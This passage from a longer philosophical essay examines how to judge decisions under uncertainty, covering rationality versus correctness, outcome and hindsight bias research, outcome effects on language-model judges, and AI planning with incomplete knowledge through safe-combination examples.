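The agent at the mine could still change his plan when the adviser spoke, but a poker player sees her opponent's cards only after she has made her decision. Suppose the pot holds $150 and calling costs $50, where calling means matching her opponent's bet so that both show their cards. She thinks she has a 40 percent chance of holding the better hand. Calling is worth 0.4 × 150 + 0.6 × (−50) = +$30 on average and folding is worth $0, so she calls. Her opponent turns over a better hand, and she loses her $50.

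The player may say "I should have folded" and still intend to call the next time she gets the same odds. Schroeder (2022), in *Rationality in Retrospect*, starts from a player like this one. He accepts that folding was the correct choice and calling was the rational one. He thinks correctness guides us before a choice, and we use rationality to assess it afterwards. This is the exact reverse of a common view he calls the naïve picture, on which rationality guides us beforehand, when we have only our own information, and we assess correctness once the cards are shown.

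### Three envelopes

The naïve picture gets much of its support from a case with the same structure as the miners case. Amy can choose one of three envelopes and keep what is in it. She knows that the first contains $1,000 and that one of the other two contains $1,500 while the other is empty, but she doesn't know which. Taking the second or the third is worth $750 on average, so she should take the first. In fact, the $1,500 is in the second.

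| Amy takes | She gets | Rational? | Correct? | Fitting response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First envelope | $1,000 | Yes | No | Praise and commiseration |
| Second envelope | $1,500 | No | Yes | Blame and congratulation |
| Third envelope | $0 | No | No | Blame and commiseration |

In Schroeder's scheme, we praise or blame Amy for how she chose, and congratulate her or commiserate with her over how things went. If the first envelope had held only $200, guessing would have been rational. We could then congratulate her on finding the $1,500 without blaming her for trying.

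Like the rescuers, Amy knows beforehand that the sensible choice is not the correct one, but this does not help her choose. She would reach the same conclusion if the first envelope held $200, and then she ought to leave it. So it seems that only rationality, not correctness, can guide her in advance.

### Schroeder's case for the reverse

Schroeder begins with what people think about when they choose. Amy thinks about where the money is, and the poker player thinks about her opponent's cards. Neither thinks about her own beliefs, as she would need to do to work out which choice was rational given her information. People can be wrong about their own minds, so a chooser who consulted her beliefs about her beliefs would only add another chance to make a mistake.

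Once the cards are shown, the player knows more than she did during the hand. She would now choose to fold that hand, but she also has to decide how to play such hands in future. She can't train herself to fold whenever her opponent has the better cards, since she won't be able to see them. She can only adjust how she responds to the information she has. Schroeder calls rationality a kind of "well-tuned performance", and argues that it must therefore depend on what happens inside the agent, since nothing else can be tuned. This is also why we praise people for rational choices and not for lucky ones.

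In both versions of the envelope example, Amy does better by learning from whether her choice was rational than from whether it was correct. Suppose she plays 100 rounds, with the $1,500 hidden at random each time. If she always takes the first envelope, she earns $100,000. If she sees where the $1,500 was after the first round, decides she chose wrongly and guesses from then on, she earns about $250 less per round. If the first envelope held $200 instead, guessing would earn about $75,000 over 100 rounds and always taking the first envelope would earn $20,000, so she would be foolish to stop guessing after drawing an empty envelope.

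The argument also gives a reason to look beyond the agent's beliefs, because reviewers who checked only whether a plan fit those beliefs would never correct the overconfidence of the man with the garage bottle.

It is less clear that thinking about rationality is unhelpful before a decision. Schroeder allows an exception when the agent's own state of mind is what matters, and such cases may be quite common. A player who knows she overrates her hands when losing has good reason to ask, before calling, whether her 40 percent estimate reflects the cards or her mood.

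### A fourth envelope

Schroeder still has to show that correctness can guide a choice in advance, which Amy's case seems to rule out. He adds an envelope and two observers. Xiao knows that the first of four envelopes contains $4,000 and that the others contain $5,000, $6,000 and nothing, in some order. Ying also knows that the $5,000 is in the second. Zach knows everything Ying knows, and also that the $6,000 is in the third. Neither observer can tell Xiao anything before she chooses. The table gives the average value of each envelope given each person's information.

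| Judge | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao | $4,000 | $3,667 | $3,667 | $3,667 |
| Ying | $4,000 | $5,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Zach | $4,000 | $5,000 | $6,000 | $0 |

Xiao thinks she ought to take the first envelope, Ying thinks the second, and Zach thinks the third. Ying bases his "ought" on neither the agent's information nor all the facts, like the adviser who knew how the water would behave but not where the miners were.

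Schroeder explains this by saying that all three use "ought" to express their own information. On this *expressivist* view, Xiao's thought that she ought to take the first envelope consists just of expectations about the money that favour that envelope, not a belief about what her information supports. She can therefore settle what to do by settling what she ought to do, without examining her own mind. Schroeder thinks contextualism and relativism both fail here, because on those theories an "ought" judgment involves a belief about one's own information.

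This keeps correctness as a guide only by redefining it. If the correct choice is the best one given all the facts, Amy still knows that the first envelope is incorrect, and knowing this still doesn't help her. Schroeder instead holds that to call a choice correct is just to say that the agent ought to have made it, using the "ought" that expresses the speaker's information. Before she chooses, Amy can think of the first envelope as correct, and once she has seen inside the second, she will think the second was correct. He suggests that philosophers came to believe in an "ought" based on all the facts because they work with invented cases, in which they know all the facts.

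Under the new definition, the reversal is milder than it sounds. Before Amy chooses, the rational envelope is the one she thinks she ought to take, as long as she has read her own information correctly. The two ways of deciding differ only in whether she thinks about the money or about herself. Schroeder also leaves open how an observer who knows less than the agent should judge what the agent ought to do. His point about looking back doesn't require any of this, because someone who thinks that correctness depends on all the facts can still agree that past choices are best reviewed for their rationality.

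### How people rate a decision that turned out badly

People who know how a decision turned out find it hard to judge the decision this way. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, tested American students for *outcome bias*, the tendency to rate a decision by its result even when the result says nothing about how good the decision was. They distinguished what only the decision-maker knows, what only the judge knows and what both know. If the decision-maker knows something the judge doesn't, a bad result may be evidence of what the decision-maker knew. So they tried to give the students everything the decision-maker had known, plus the outcome.

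The best-known scenario concerns a man of 55 whose heart condition has forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from it. In some versions his physician decides to operate, and in others the man makes the decision. The operation succeeds in some versions, and in others he dies. The experimenters asked the students to rate the decision and the quality of thinking behind it, from −3 ("incorrect and inexcusable") to +3 ("clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable"). The physician's decision received an average rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when it failed.

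| Experiment | Students | What they rated | Average advantage of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Medical decisions, −3 to +3 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 41 | Medical decisions, −30 to +30 | 4.97 for physicians' decisions on surgery, 4.15 for patients', 3.50 for decisions on tests |
| 3 | 40 | Gambles for money, −30 to +30 | 9.91 |
| 4 | 29 | Physicians' decisions, −30 to +30, and their competence, 0 to 100 | 2.90 and 3.41 |

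The effect was far from universal. In the first experiment, each student rated both versions of every case. They gave the two versions the same rating in 46 percent of the pairs, rated the success higher in 44 percent, and rated the failure higher in 9 percent.

The gambles give the least reason to judge a decision by its result. A man chooses between $200 for certain and an 80 percent chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. Baron and Hershey told the students to assume that a fair roulette wheel decided the result and that the man had no relevant information beyond what they had been given. Students rated his decision to gamble 7.5 on average when he won and −6.5 when he lost. Even when he took the $200, they rated his decision 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

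In the fifth experiment, 111 students imagined another student choosing a deck of cards for both of them. A red card would win each of them $20. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the proportions in the other, the mystery deck. In two of the four versions, the other student drew first from the mystery deck, put the card back and switched to the half-red deck. Each participant saw one version, in which both draws won or both lost.

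Here the loser made the better decision. If every proportion of red cards was equally likely at the start, drawing one red card from the mystery deck raises the chance that the next is red to about two thirds, and drawing one black card lowers it to about one third. The winner gave up a two-thirds chance for an even one, while the loser improved a one-third chance to an even one. Yet 13 of the 29 students who read about the winner became more willing to let that person choose for them, and only one became less willing. For the loser, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

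Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass scenario online with 692 people, each of whom read one version. Their preregistered plan also included questions to check that participants understood who decided, what the risk was and how the operation ended. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a difference of 1.10 standard deviations. They rated the patient's decision 1.76 after a success and 0.90 after a failure, a difference of 0.77 standard deviations. Effects for this scenario were smaller in the first experiment, 0.53 and 0.21, but its students could remember and repeat their earlier answers, so the sizes aren't strictly comparable.

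### Whether the raters made a mistake

The ratings of the gamblers are hard to defend as judgments of how well they thought. The man's chance of winning was 80 percent whether he won or lost, so the result of the spin couldn't show that he had thought badly. Baron and Hershey admit they can't rule out that students doubted what they were told about the man's information, but there is very little to doubt about a roulette wheel.

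The bypass ratings are weaker evidence of error. The scenario gives the average death rate but doesn't say that the physician knew nothing else about this man, so a reader might reasonably suspect that a patient who died had looked frail beforehand. The original study and the replication both found a larger effect for physicians than for patients, as one would expect if some readers suspected that the physician had missed something. In their fourth experiment, Baron and Hershey removed most of the grounds for this suspicion by telling students that the physician had no further relevant information, that there was none to discover and that somebody else performed the operation. The outcome still affected the ratings, though by only 2.90 points on a 60-point scale.

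People may also disagree about what they are rating. Seven of the eight students whom Baron and Hershey asked in the first experiment said that outcomes should not count. In the replication, only 44 people leaned that way. When asked whether one should take the outcome into account, participants gave an average answer above 4 on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"). Most of them were rating decisions as they thought they should. They arguably use "good decision" differently from a decision analyst, but their ratings do not show that they failed to apply their own standard. The 44 who leaned against counting outcomes did fail to apply theirs, since on average they rated the decision at 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure. That is a difference of 0.64 standard deviations, though with so few people the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.1.

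Neither study included a group who read about the decision without its outcome, so we can't tell from their results whether raters mark decisions down for bad luck, up for good luck, or both. The results also aren't evidence against holding people responsible for what they cause. Baron and Hershey accept that it can make sense to punish more severely when the harm is greater, partly because it is usually hard to find out what the person knew.

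### What an outcome can reveal about the evidence

Outcome bias, as Baron and Hershey define it, can occur even when the judge knows the probabilities. *Hindsight bias* distorts the judge's estimate of those probabilities. In *Hindsight Bias* (2012), Roese and Vohs define it as believing that an event is more predictable after it becomes known than before. In their example, a voter in August 2008 gives Barack Obama a 60 percent chance of becoming president. After Obama wins, the voter concludes that his chances in August were at least 80 percent.

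Psychologists generally treat this as a failure of reasoning. The philosopher Brian Hedden, in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, argues that it is often perfectly rational. Let H be the event and S the degree to which the agent's evidence supported H. On one of his two definitions, a judge shows hindsight bias if, for some threshold t,

P(S > t | H) > P(S > t)

Learning that H happened makes the judge more confident that the agent's evidence strongly supported H. Hedden gives two reasons why it often should have this effect.

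Judges rarely know everything the agent knew. Suppose a reviewer of the bypass case knows that the operation kills 8 percent of ordinary patients, but she hasn't seen this man's file. She thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the file contained a warning sign, which would have put his risk at 40 percent and made the operation a bad idea. Then she learns that he died.

P(warning | death) = (0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.08) = 0.04 / 0.112 ≈ 0.36

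She should now think it 36 percent likely that the physician had a warning and ignored it, up from 10 percent. If the man had survived, the figure would have fallen to about 7 percent. So the death gives her good reason to think worse of the decision, though the physician still probably decided well.

Hedden's other reason applies even when the judge has all the agent's evidence, because she may be unsure what it supports. Someone has data on exposure to a chemical and a rare cancer, but can't remember how to write one step of the statistical formula. Written one way, the formula gives an exposed person a 0.999 probability of cancer, and written the other way, 0.001. He thinks each version equally likely to be right. Then he hears that an exposed person did get the cancer. His confidence in the first version should rise from 0.5 to

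(0.5 × 0.999) / (0.5 × 0.999 + 0.5 × 0.001) = 0.999

The cancer didn't change the data or what they supported, but he has learned something about what they supported. Someone could object that a perfect reasoner would have known the right formula and had nothing to learn from the outcome. Hedden doubts that perfect reasoners would always be certain how strongly a body of evidence supports a hypothesis. He adds that even if they would be, hindsight is still the right response for the rest of us.

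Hedden doesn't defend every case, since people can shift their estimates too far, or shift them because it flatters them. Gerken (2024) replies in *Assessing the Evidence for Outcome Bias and Hindsight Bias* that psychologists often recognise Hedden's two points and design their studies around them. That is true of Baron and Hershey, who wrote that if we know nothing except the outcome, it is reasonable to suspect that a disaster came from a bad decision. Neither of Hedden's reasons justifies the lower ratings that students gave the losing gambler, because the students knew what evidence the gambler had and what it supported.

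### Learning from the outcome without borrowing it

When the patient dies, two of the reviewer's estimates change. Her probability that the operation would kill him rises to 100 percent. Her estimate of the risk given the physician's evidence rises from 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 8 = 11.2 percent to 0.36 × 40 + 0.64 × 8, or roughly 19 percent. She can use only the second change to judge whether the physician decided rationally. If she judged him as though he had known the patient would die, she would be replacing his information with hers, and every fatal operation would count as irrational.

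She can check which of the two she is doing by imagining that she has seen the whole file, that it contains no warning, and that she is sure it supports a risk of 8 percent. The death would then give her no further evidence about the decision, so her rating should be the same as if the man had lived. If it is still lower, she is no longer using the death as evidence about what the physician knew.

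By the same test, a spectator who hasn't seen the player's cards can take her loss as some evidence that they were weak and that she was reckless to call. Once he has seen them and worked out that she had a 40 percent chance of winning, he learns nothing more from the loss about how she played.

Judging one's own past is a little different, because the judge once had all the evidence. Sanchirico (2003), in *Finding Error*, separates hindsight about oneself from hindsight about other people, and defends hindsight about other people on the grounds that an outcome changes my own estimate, which is evidence about yours. The LessWrong post *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias* also defends hindsight about oneself, for pundits who come to think they saw an event coming more clearly than they had said. A commenter on the post objected that if someone honestly stated a probability, no later event can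 change the fact that it was her opinion. She can still discover that she misjudged the evidence. This seems right about a player who said "40 percent" aloud before calling. Losing can't show that she really thought her chances were worse, but it might prompt her to count the cards again.

The distinction matters in court, where jurors must decide whether a defendant took reasonable care, usually knowing that somebody got hurt. In one of Hedden's examples, jurors who know that a train derailed think the railway's evidence made a derailment more likely than they otherwise would, and are more willing to find the company negligent. Legal scholars have proposed hiding the outcome from jurors, or having judges or experts decide instead. Hedden thinks this may make verdicts less accurate, because a short briefing can't convey everything that a long-serving railway employee had noticed about the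 track. Wittlin likewise argues in *Hindsight Evidence* that bad outcomes can be evidence of bad decisions. Their argument is weaker when good records show the court most of what the defendant knew. It also doesn't justify judging the railway by what people learned only from the crash.

### Language models as judges

Developers now use language models to score the work of other AI systems, and those judges can also know how a task ended. *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (2026) compares scores that one model, Qwen3-32B, gave to the same task attempts under the same instructions, with and without the result of the final check. The scores were meant to assess how an AI system had gone about the task. Giving the judge the result made its scores better at telling the attempts apart, raising a measure of this ability by 0.103, to 0.831. The paper treats the increase as inflation, because a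 judge given the result can simply repeat it.

The experiment shows that an outcome can affect a score meant to measure process. It does not show that the judge marks attempts down for bad luck, because the researchers didn't separate attempts that failed through bad luck from those that failed through poor work. A direct test would copy the roulette experiment by pairing one decision and its stated odds with two different outcomes.

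*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes a related weakness called fallacy oversight, in which a model judge ignores errors in the reasoning and checks only whether the final result is correct. Such a judge would favour an Amy who guessed the second envelope over one who took the first. Scoring decisions automatically against their results has the same drawback. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) points out that a language model's decision can be sound on the information it had and still score badly against outcomes generated under different information. The problem also affects AI systems that developers train on ratings given in hindsight.

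Hiding the outcome from the judge removes the most obvious source of hindsight, but the judge also needs to see the information the agent had. In experiments on seven public datasets, *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that what a model judge saw mattered more than which model it was. Showing the judge the material an answer was generated from raised the share of faults it caught by 32 percentage points. A reference alone did not help. The judge's balanced accuracy was 0.552 with the reference and 0.565 without it, where guessing would score 0.5.

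For decisions about real events, even hiding the outcome may not be enough, because the model may have learned it in training. For example, the training data of a model reviewing a 2020 investment may include what the market did next. *HindsightBench* (2026) offers a way to audit models for such hindsight by observing their behaviour on decision tasks set at particular dates.

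## A safe whose combination the agent does not know

A poker player would do very well if she called whenever she held the better hand, but she can't follow that plan because she doesn't know which hands those are. Artificial intelligence researchers met the same problem when they tried to write programs that make plans, and one of their standard examples is a locked safe. Almost anyone can turn the dial, and some sequence of turns opens the door, but someone who doesn't know the combination can open the safe only by luck.

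### Knowing which action to take

The computer scientist Robert Moore worked through the example in detail in *Reasoning about Knowledge and Action* (1980), a revision of his 1979 MIT thesis. He had published a conference paper with the same title in 1977. At the time, almost all planning programs were designed as if they had all the relevant information. They counted a goal as achievable if the agent was physically able to do something that would achieve it. Moore thought a planner also had to check whether the agent had the information to carry out the plan, and work out how to get any that was missing.

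A programmer could simply add "knows the combination" to the conditions for dialling. Moore thought this missed what the safe has in common with other cases. To phone someone, you need their number, and a robot told to put "my favourite block" back in its original position needs to know which block and which position. In all of them, the agent has to know which action the instruction describes. So Moore held that an agent can achieve a goal by a simple action only if two things are true:

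1. The agent knows which action the description refers to.
2. The agent knows that doing it will achieve the goal.

Suppose Martin wants to open a safe whose code is 47, but he knows only that the code is 12, 47 or 83. He knows that "dial the combination of this safe" would work, but not which number to dial. He also knows how to "dial 47", but doesn't know that it would open the safe. Both descriptions refer to the same action, and he can't knowingly open the safe under either description.

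Moore credited John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes with being the first AI researchers to notice the problem, in 1969. They suggested that a person can always feasibly dial their idea of the combination, and that this opens the safe if the idea is right. Moore objected that this condition for feasibility is too weak. Anyone who understands dials can dial 47, and dialling 47 opens Martin's safe, so it would follow that anyone who understands dials could open it.

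Moore's conditions cover only factual knowledge. Someone can know all about fingering and musical notation and still be unable to play the piano. Moore treated skills like piano playing as physical requirements, in the same category as having hands.

### Uniform strategies

Logicians have since developed formal languages for stating what agents can bring about when they see only part of their situation. Belardinelli, Condurache and colleagues (2022), in *Bisimulations for Verifying Strategic Abilities*, set out the standard definitions, which they use to check the security of voting systems. A *state* is a complete description of the situation at a moment. Two states s and s′ are *indistinguishable* for an agent, written s ~ s′, if the agent has the same information in both. A *strategy* σ assigns an action to every state, and it is *uniform* if it assigns the same action to states the agent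 can't tell apart:

if s ~ s′, then σ(s) = σ(s′)

Martin's safe has three possible states before he dials, one for each code. He can dial any of the three codes in each state, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 strategies. Only one opens the safe in every state, by dialling 12 if the code is 12, 47 if it is 47 and 83 if it is 83. That strategy isn't uniform, so Martin can't follow it. Only three strategies are uniform: always dial 12, always dial 47 and always dial 83.

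Uniformity also limits dishonest people. Belardinelli and colleagues describe a small model of an election in which a corrupt official can refuse to publish the result but can't see how the voter voted. The official can always publish the result or always suppress it, but can't suppress only the votes for one candidate.

### Objective and subjective ability

Once we consider only uniform strategies, there are still two definitions of being able to achieve a goal:

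- *Objective ability*: some uniform strategy succeeds from the actual state.
- *Subjective ability*: some uniform strategy succeeds from every state the agent considers possible.

Martin has the objective ability to open the safe, because "always dial 47" is uniform and 47 is the code. He doesn't have the subjective ability, because that strategy fails if the code is 12 or 83, and each of his other two strategies also fails in two of the three states. So there can be a plan that he could follow and that would work, but that he has no way to pick out. *Representing Strategies* (2016) makes the general point that an agent can ensure a result by following a uniform strategy without knowing that the strategy ensures it.

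There is a middle position too. Martin knows that one of his three strategies will work, because each possible code has a strategy that opens the safe. Naumov and Tao (2017), in *Together We Know How to Achieve*, give the example of a traveller at a fork, where a sign says that one road leads to prosperity and the other to death. She knows that there is a way to reach prosperity, but she doesn't know how to reach it. Philosophers call the first kind of knowledge *de dicto* and the second *de re*, and *Dealing with imperfect information in Strategy Logic* (2019) uses these terms to separate three readings of "the agent can". If Win(σ, s) means that strategy σ succeeds from state s, the readings are:

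- Some uniform strategy works: ∃σ Win(σ, s)
- The agent knows that some strategy works: ∀s′ ~ s, ∃σ Win(σ, s′)
- The agent knows of a strategy that it works: ∃σ, ∀s′ ~ s, Win(σ, s′)

The last two lines contain the same symbols in a different order. If Martin knows only that some strategy works, the successful strategy can be different for each code. To know of a particular strategy that it works, he needs one that succeeds whatever the code is. The table checks each reading in four situations. The actual code is 47 in all four.

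| What Martin knows | Some strategy works | He knows that some strategy works | He knows of a strategy that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code is 12, 47 or 83 | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same, but the lock may be jammed | Yes | No | No |
| The code is 47 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The code is 12, 47 or 83, and 00 opens every safe of this make | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the last row, he still doesn't know the code, but he can open the safe because dialling 00 works in all three states. Subjective ability therefore doesn't require an agent to know which state is actual. The rescuers at the mine were in a similar position. They knew that some plan would save all ten miners but not which one, and they knew of a plan that would save nine.

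*The Complexity of Synthesizing Uniform Strategies* (2013) describes a way to turn subjective ability into objective ability. The method adds an artificial starting point from which an opponent can move the game to any position the agent can't distinguish from the real one. In Martin's case, it is as if an enemy could choose which of the three codes opens the safe. Martin has subjective ability only if he could beat this enemy. Even someone who is 99 percent sure of the code fails this standard, just as Martin does with a one-in-three chance.

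The logics also idealise what the agent knows. Every state is indistinguishable from itself, so the actual state is always among those the agent considers possible. If Martin wrongly remembers the code as 12 and is certain of it, the definitions still treat the actual code, 47, as possible for him. In Naumov and Tao's system, an agent who doesn't know how to do something always knows that she doesn't, but a man who is certain of the wrong code is unaware that he doesn't know how to open the safe. These logics therefore treat the agent's information as what she knows rather than what she believes. The man who mistook petrol for gin could be sure of his plan and still lack the subjective ability to get a gin and tonic from that bottle.

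For a group, one must also decide how to combine what its members know. Suppose Martin knows only that the code isn't 12, his colleague Petra knows only that it isn't 83, and Martin will do the dialling. Belardinelli and colleagues require the pair's strategy to succeed from every state that either member considers possible. Those states cover all three codes, so the pair lacks subjective ability. Naumov and Tao count only the states that neither member can rule out, which leaves just 47, so the pair knows how to open the safe. Their definition suits a panel of experts who pool what they know, while the stricter one seems fairer to colleagues who haven't spoken to each other.

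### Paying to find out

Martin can learn the code if there is a manual that gives it. Moore noticed that his own two conditions were too strict for a plan like "read the manual, then dial the code it gives", because Martin can't say in advance which number he will dial. Moore therefore relaxed the conditions for plans with several steps. At the start, an agent needs to know only what to do first and that he will know what to do next at each later step. In the logicians' terms, reading the manual makes the three states distinguishable, so a uniform strategy can then assign a different code to each.

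Reading the code helps Martin only if he still remembers it when he gets back to the safe. Naumov and Tao describe an agent who chooses between two situations and then forgets which one she chose. She knows that some action will achieve her goal, but not which one. Martin would be in the same position if he forgot the code.

Whether Martin should use this ability depends on whether the manual is worth its price. Suppose the safe holds a prize worth 90, Martin has one attempt, the manual costs 10, and the three codes are equally likely given his information. The table shows the expected values, with the cost of the manual subtracted.

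| Plan | On Martin's information | On all the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Dial 47 now | 30 | 90 |
| Dial 12 or 83 now | 30 | 0 |
| Read the manual, then dial the code it gives | 80 | 80 |

Reading is Martin's best plan. An omniscient assessor would call it a waste of 10, because Martin could have dialled 47 straight away. If the manual costs c, reading is worth 90 − c and guessing is worth 30, so on his information he should read whenever c is less than 60. That 60 is the *value of information*, which is the expected value of his best plan if he could learn the code for free, minus the expected value of his best plan without learning it.

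The manual is worth less to him as he becomes more confident. If q is the probability of his most likely code, guessing is worth 90q, and he should pay up to 90(1 − q) for the manual. At a price of 10, he should read it unless q is above 8/9, or about 89 percent.

The value of a note also depends on what else he has learned. A note that ruled out one wrong code would raise his chance from a third to a half, so it would be worth 45 − 30 = 15. Once he had that note, one ruling out the other wrong code would be worth 90 − 45 = 45.

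An omniscient assessor would object to any spending on information, however cheap or useful. She knows which action the inquiry would lead to, and taking that action directly always saves the cost. The film-goer's informed self saw no point in looking up the times for the same reason. If we judged inquiry by all the facts, a doctor who ordered a blood test and a doctor who consulted a horoscope would both have wasted money, and the horoscope would look better if it were cheaper. We can use this standard to identify the best code to dial, but not to tell good research from bad.

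An evaluator who knows more than Martin can disagree with him without knowing the code. Suppose a shop assistant knows that the manual is for a different model, whose code has nothing to do with this safe. On her information, reading and then dialling is worth 30 − 10 = 20, so he would do better to guess. Moore's account of tests explains Martin's mistake. In Moore's example, litmus paper turns red in acid. To learn from the colour, a person must know that the test took place, see the colour and know how it depends on the acidity. Martin can read the number in the manual, but he is wrong about how it relates to the safe's code.

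Martin can include any doubts about the manual in his calculation. Suppose he thinks it is right with probability r, and that the other two codes are equally likely if it is wrong. As long as r is at least a third, reading the manual is worth 90r − 10, which beats guessing when r is above 4/9. So on his information, a manual with only a 50% chance of being right is still worth buying for 10.

### When the plan is judged

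Martin knows more after reading than he did before, so the agent's information changes during the plan. An evaluator also has to specify whether they are judging the plan by what Martin knew when he adopted it or by what he knew at each step.

In some conditions the choice makes no difference. Roy (2005), in *What does Game Theory have to do with Plans?*, explains that a strategy in game theory specifies a move for every point where the player might have to choose, including points the strategy itself would keep the player from reaching. An ideal agent, with unlimited time and computing power, could work out all these moves in advance. If such an agent also remembers everything and revises his probabilities correctly, and nothing happens that he hadn't allowed for, the strategy that was best at the start remains best at each step he reaches.

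People's plans are rarely like this. Roy contrasts strategies with plans as the philosopher Michael Bratman describes them, which people leave partly blank because they can't work out every detail beforehand, and fill in later using what they know by then. It can be rational to adopt a plan but irrational to carry it out, or the other way round. Suppose Martin sensibly decides to buy the manual, and on the way to the shop the owner of the safe tells him that the code is 47. If he buys the manual anyway, out of habit, he carries out irrationally a plan that was rational to adopt. Now suppose he decides at breakfast to dial 47 because it is his age. Adopting this plan is irrational, because it is worth 30 and reading the manual would be worth 80. But if the owner tells him the code before he dials, he then has excellent reason to carry out the plan.

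An evaluator assessing how well Martin plans should use the information he had when he adopted the plan. To learn whether he notices new information and changes his plans when he should, the evaluator has to look at each step, but shouldn't expect him to reconsider everything each time. On Bratman's view, plans are useful partly because they are fairly stable, which saves the effort of constant deliberation. An agent who misses a small improvement because he wasn't looking for one may have been managing his time well.

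The remaining steps of a plan can also be rational when the whole plan is not, even if both are judged on the same information. Suppose Martin pays 10 for the manual and then discovers that the code is in a second volume, which costs 55. Had he known this at the start, he would have guessed, since guessing is worth 30 and reading both volumes is worth only 90 − 65 = 25. Now that he has spent the 10, he can expect to finish with 30 − 10 = 20 if he guesses and will finish with 25 if he buys the second volume, so he should buy it. Whether it was rational to read both volumes therefore depends on whether the question is about starting the plan or continuing it.

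### Whether there is a best plan

All the rankings so far compare plans from a short list. The philosopher John Pollock, who also worked on artificial intelligence, argued that without such a list there may be no best plan to find. In *The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents* (2003), he claims that "optimal plan" can't be defined, and that even if it could, it would be unreasonable to require agents to find one.

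Pollock agreed that we should often evaluate plans instead of single actions. In *Against Optimality*, he describes an agent with a one-ton truck who has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver. Carrying both at once may damage the springs, but it beats any other single trip because the others leave half the cargo behind. Making two trips may be better still, but we can see this only by evaluating them together. Martin's purchase of the manual also has to be evaluated as part of a plan. On its own it is worth −10, and it is worth making only because he will then dial the code.

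His objection concerns what happens when one tries to choose the plan with the highest expected value. Suppose an office robot has to deliver a copy of a document to one of two offices. Delivering to office 1 is worth 10, and delivering to office 2 is worth 8 because it is further away. The robot could also recharge its battery afterwards, which is worth 5. Delivering to office 2 and then recharging is therefore worth 13, more than just delivering to office 1, and the two plans compete because only one office needs the copy. Delivering to office 1 and then recharging is worth 15, but that plan in turn has a lower expected value than delivering to office 2, recharging and doing some other useful job.

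If plan P1 is better than plan P2, there is usually an unrelated plan P3 that is worth more than the difference between them, so P2 + P3 is better than P1. If an agent may adopt a plan only when no competing plan has a higher expected value, it can almost never adopt one.

The obvious reply is that the comparison was unfair, because only one of the plans included recharging. When P3 is worth the same whichever plan it accompanies, adding it to both leaves the difference between them unchanged:

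EV(P1 + P3) − EV(P2 + P3) = EV(P1) − EV(P2)

The robot should deliver to office 1 whether or not it recharges, and Martin should read the manual whether or not he also plans to visit the dentist. So Pollock's argument doesn't undermine the ordinary judgment that reading the manual is better than guessing.

The reply fails when the additional plan interacts with the original ones. Suppose reading the manual takes all afternoon, which Martin could otherwise spend on a job that pays 100. Guessing and then doing the job is worth 130, while reading is worth 80 and leaves no time for the job. He should guess, even though reading is the better way to open the safe. An evaluator who looks only at the safe will mistakenly call his guess irrational because she leaves out the plans that include the job, even if she is right about the codes, the manual and what Martin knows about both.

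One could try to avoid the problem by comparing only complete plans, which cover everything the agent will ever do. If there are finitely many of these, at least one must have the highest expected value, so "optimal" is well defined for them. Strategies in game theory are complete in this sense, but only within a game whose moves have already been listed. Pollock accepted that engineers might build a successful mail-delivery robot that searches for the best plan in a limited domain of this kind. He was concerned with agents that have no such limits, such as a rover exploring an unknown planet. The rover may discover that sand of a certain colour is soft enough to trap it, or see a sandstorm coming and acquire the new goal of finding shelter. It can't redo all its planning each time, so it has to make many small plans for separate goals, and the objection holds for small plans.

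Pollock proposed replacing the search for optimal plans with "locally global planning". Whatever the details of a replacement, it seems sensible to ask how much a small plan would add to everything else the agent is going to do, because this counts the lost afternoon against the manual but ignores the dentist.

I think Pollock is right that "the best plan" has no definite meaning until we specify which plans are being compared, but that is a reason to specify them rather than to stop ranking plans. The omniscient assessor has to specify them too. She knows the safe's code, but she also knows next week's winning lottery numbers, so if buying a ticket counts as one of Martin's options for the afternoon, dialling 47 is no longer the correct choice.

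## A mistaken computer user and a misunderstood robot

The shop assistant who knew that Martin had chosen the wrong manual would help him more by telling him which of his beliefs was false than by telling him only that his plan was bad. To do that, she has to work out what he believes and keep it separate from her own beliefs. In the 1980s the computer scientist Martha Pollack (not the John Pollock who argued against optimal plans) wrote a program that did this for people with questions about computer mail.

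Other question-answering programs of the time also tried to infer the plan behind a question. Pollack (1986), in *A Model of Plan Inference*, objected that they assumed the user and the program had the same beliefs about what actions do. In her main example, a user wants to stop Tom from reading his mail file, and asks how to set its permissions so that only faculty can read it. He thinks this will keep Tom out, but Tom is the system manager, and file permissions don't apply to him. A program that assumes the user shares its beliefs can't explain why he is asking.

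### What it takes to have a plan

Bratman had pointed out that the word "plan" can mean either a structure, such as a list of actions that lead to a certain result under certain conditions, or a state of mind. Researchers who wrote planning programs had used the first sense. Pollack needed the second, because her program had to work out what users had in mind, including their mistakes. She gives the example of planning to find out how her friend Kathy is by phoning the hospital and asking for Kathy's room. If Kathy has already gone home, the call won't reach her, but Pollack still has a plan.

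On her definition, someone has a plan to achieve a goal by doing a set of acts if:

1. He believes that he can do each act.
2. He believes that doing them will achieve the goal.
3. He believes that each act plays a role in the plan.
4. He intends to do each act.
5. He intends to do them as a way of achieving the goal.
6. He intends each act to play a role in the plan.

The user believes that he can change the permissions and that doing so will keep Tom out, and he intends to change them for that purpose. Clauses 3 and 6 add nothing to clauses 2 and 5 here, because his plan has only one act. They matter in longer plans, such as typing a command to delete a message in order to tidy the mail file, where each act has to contribute to the next.

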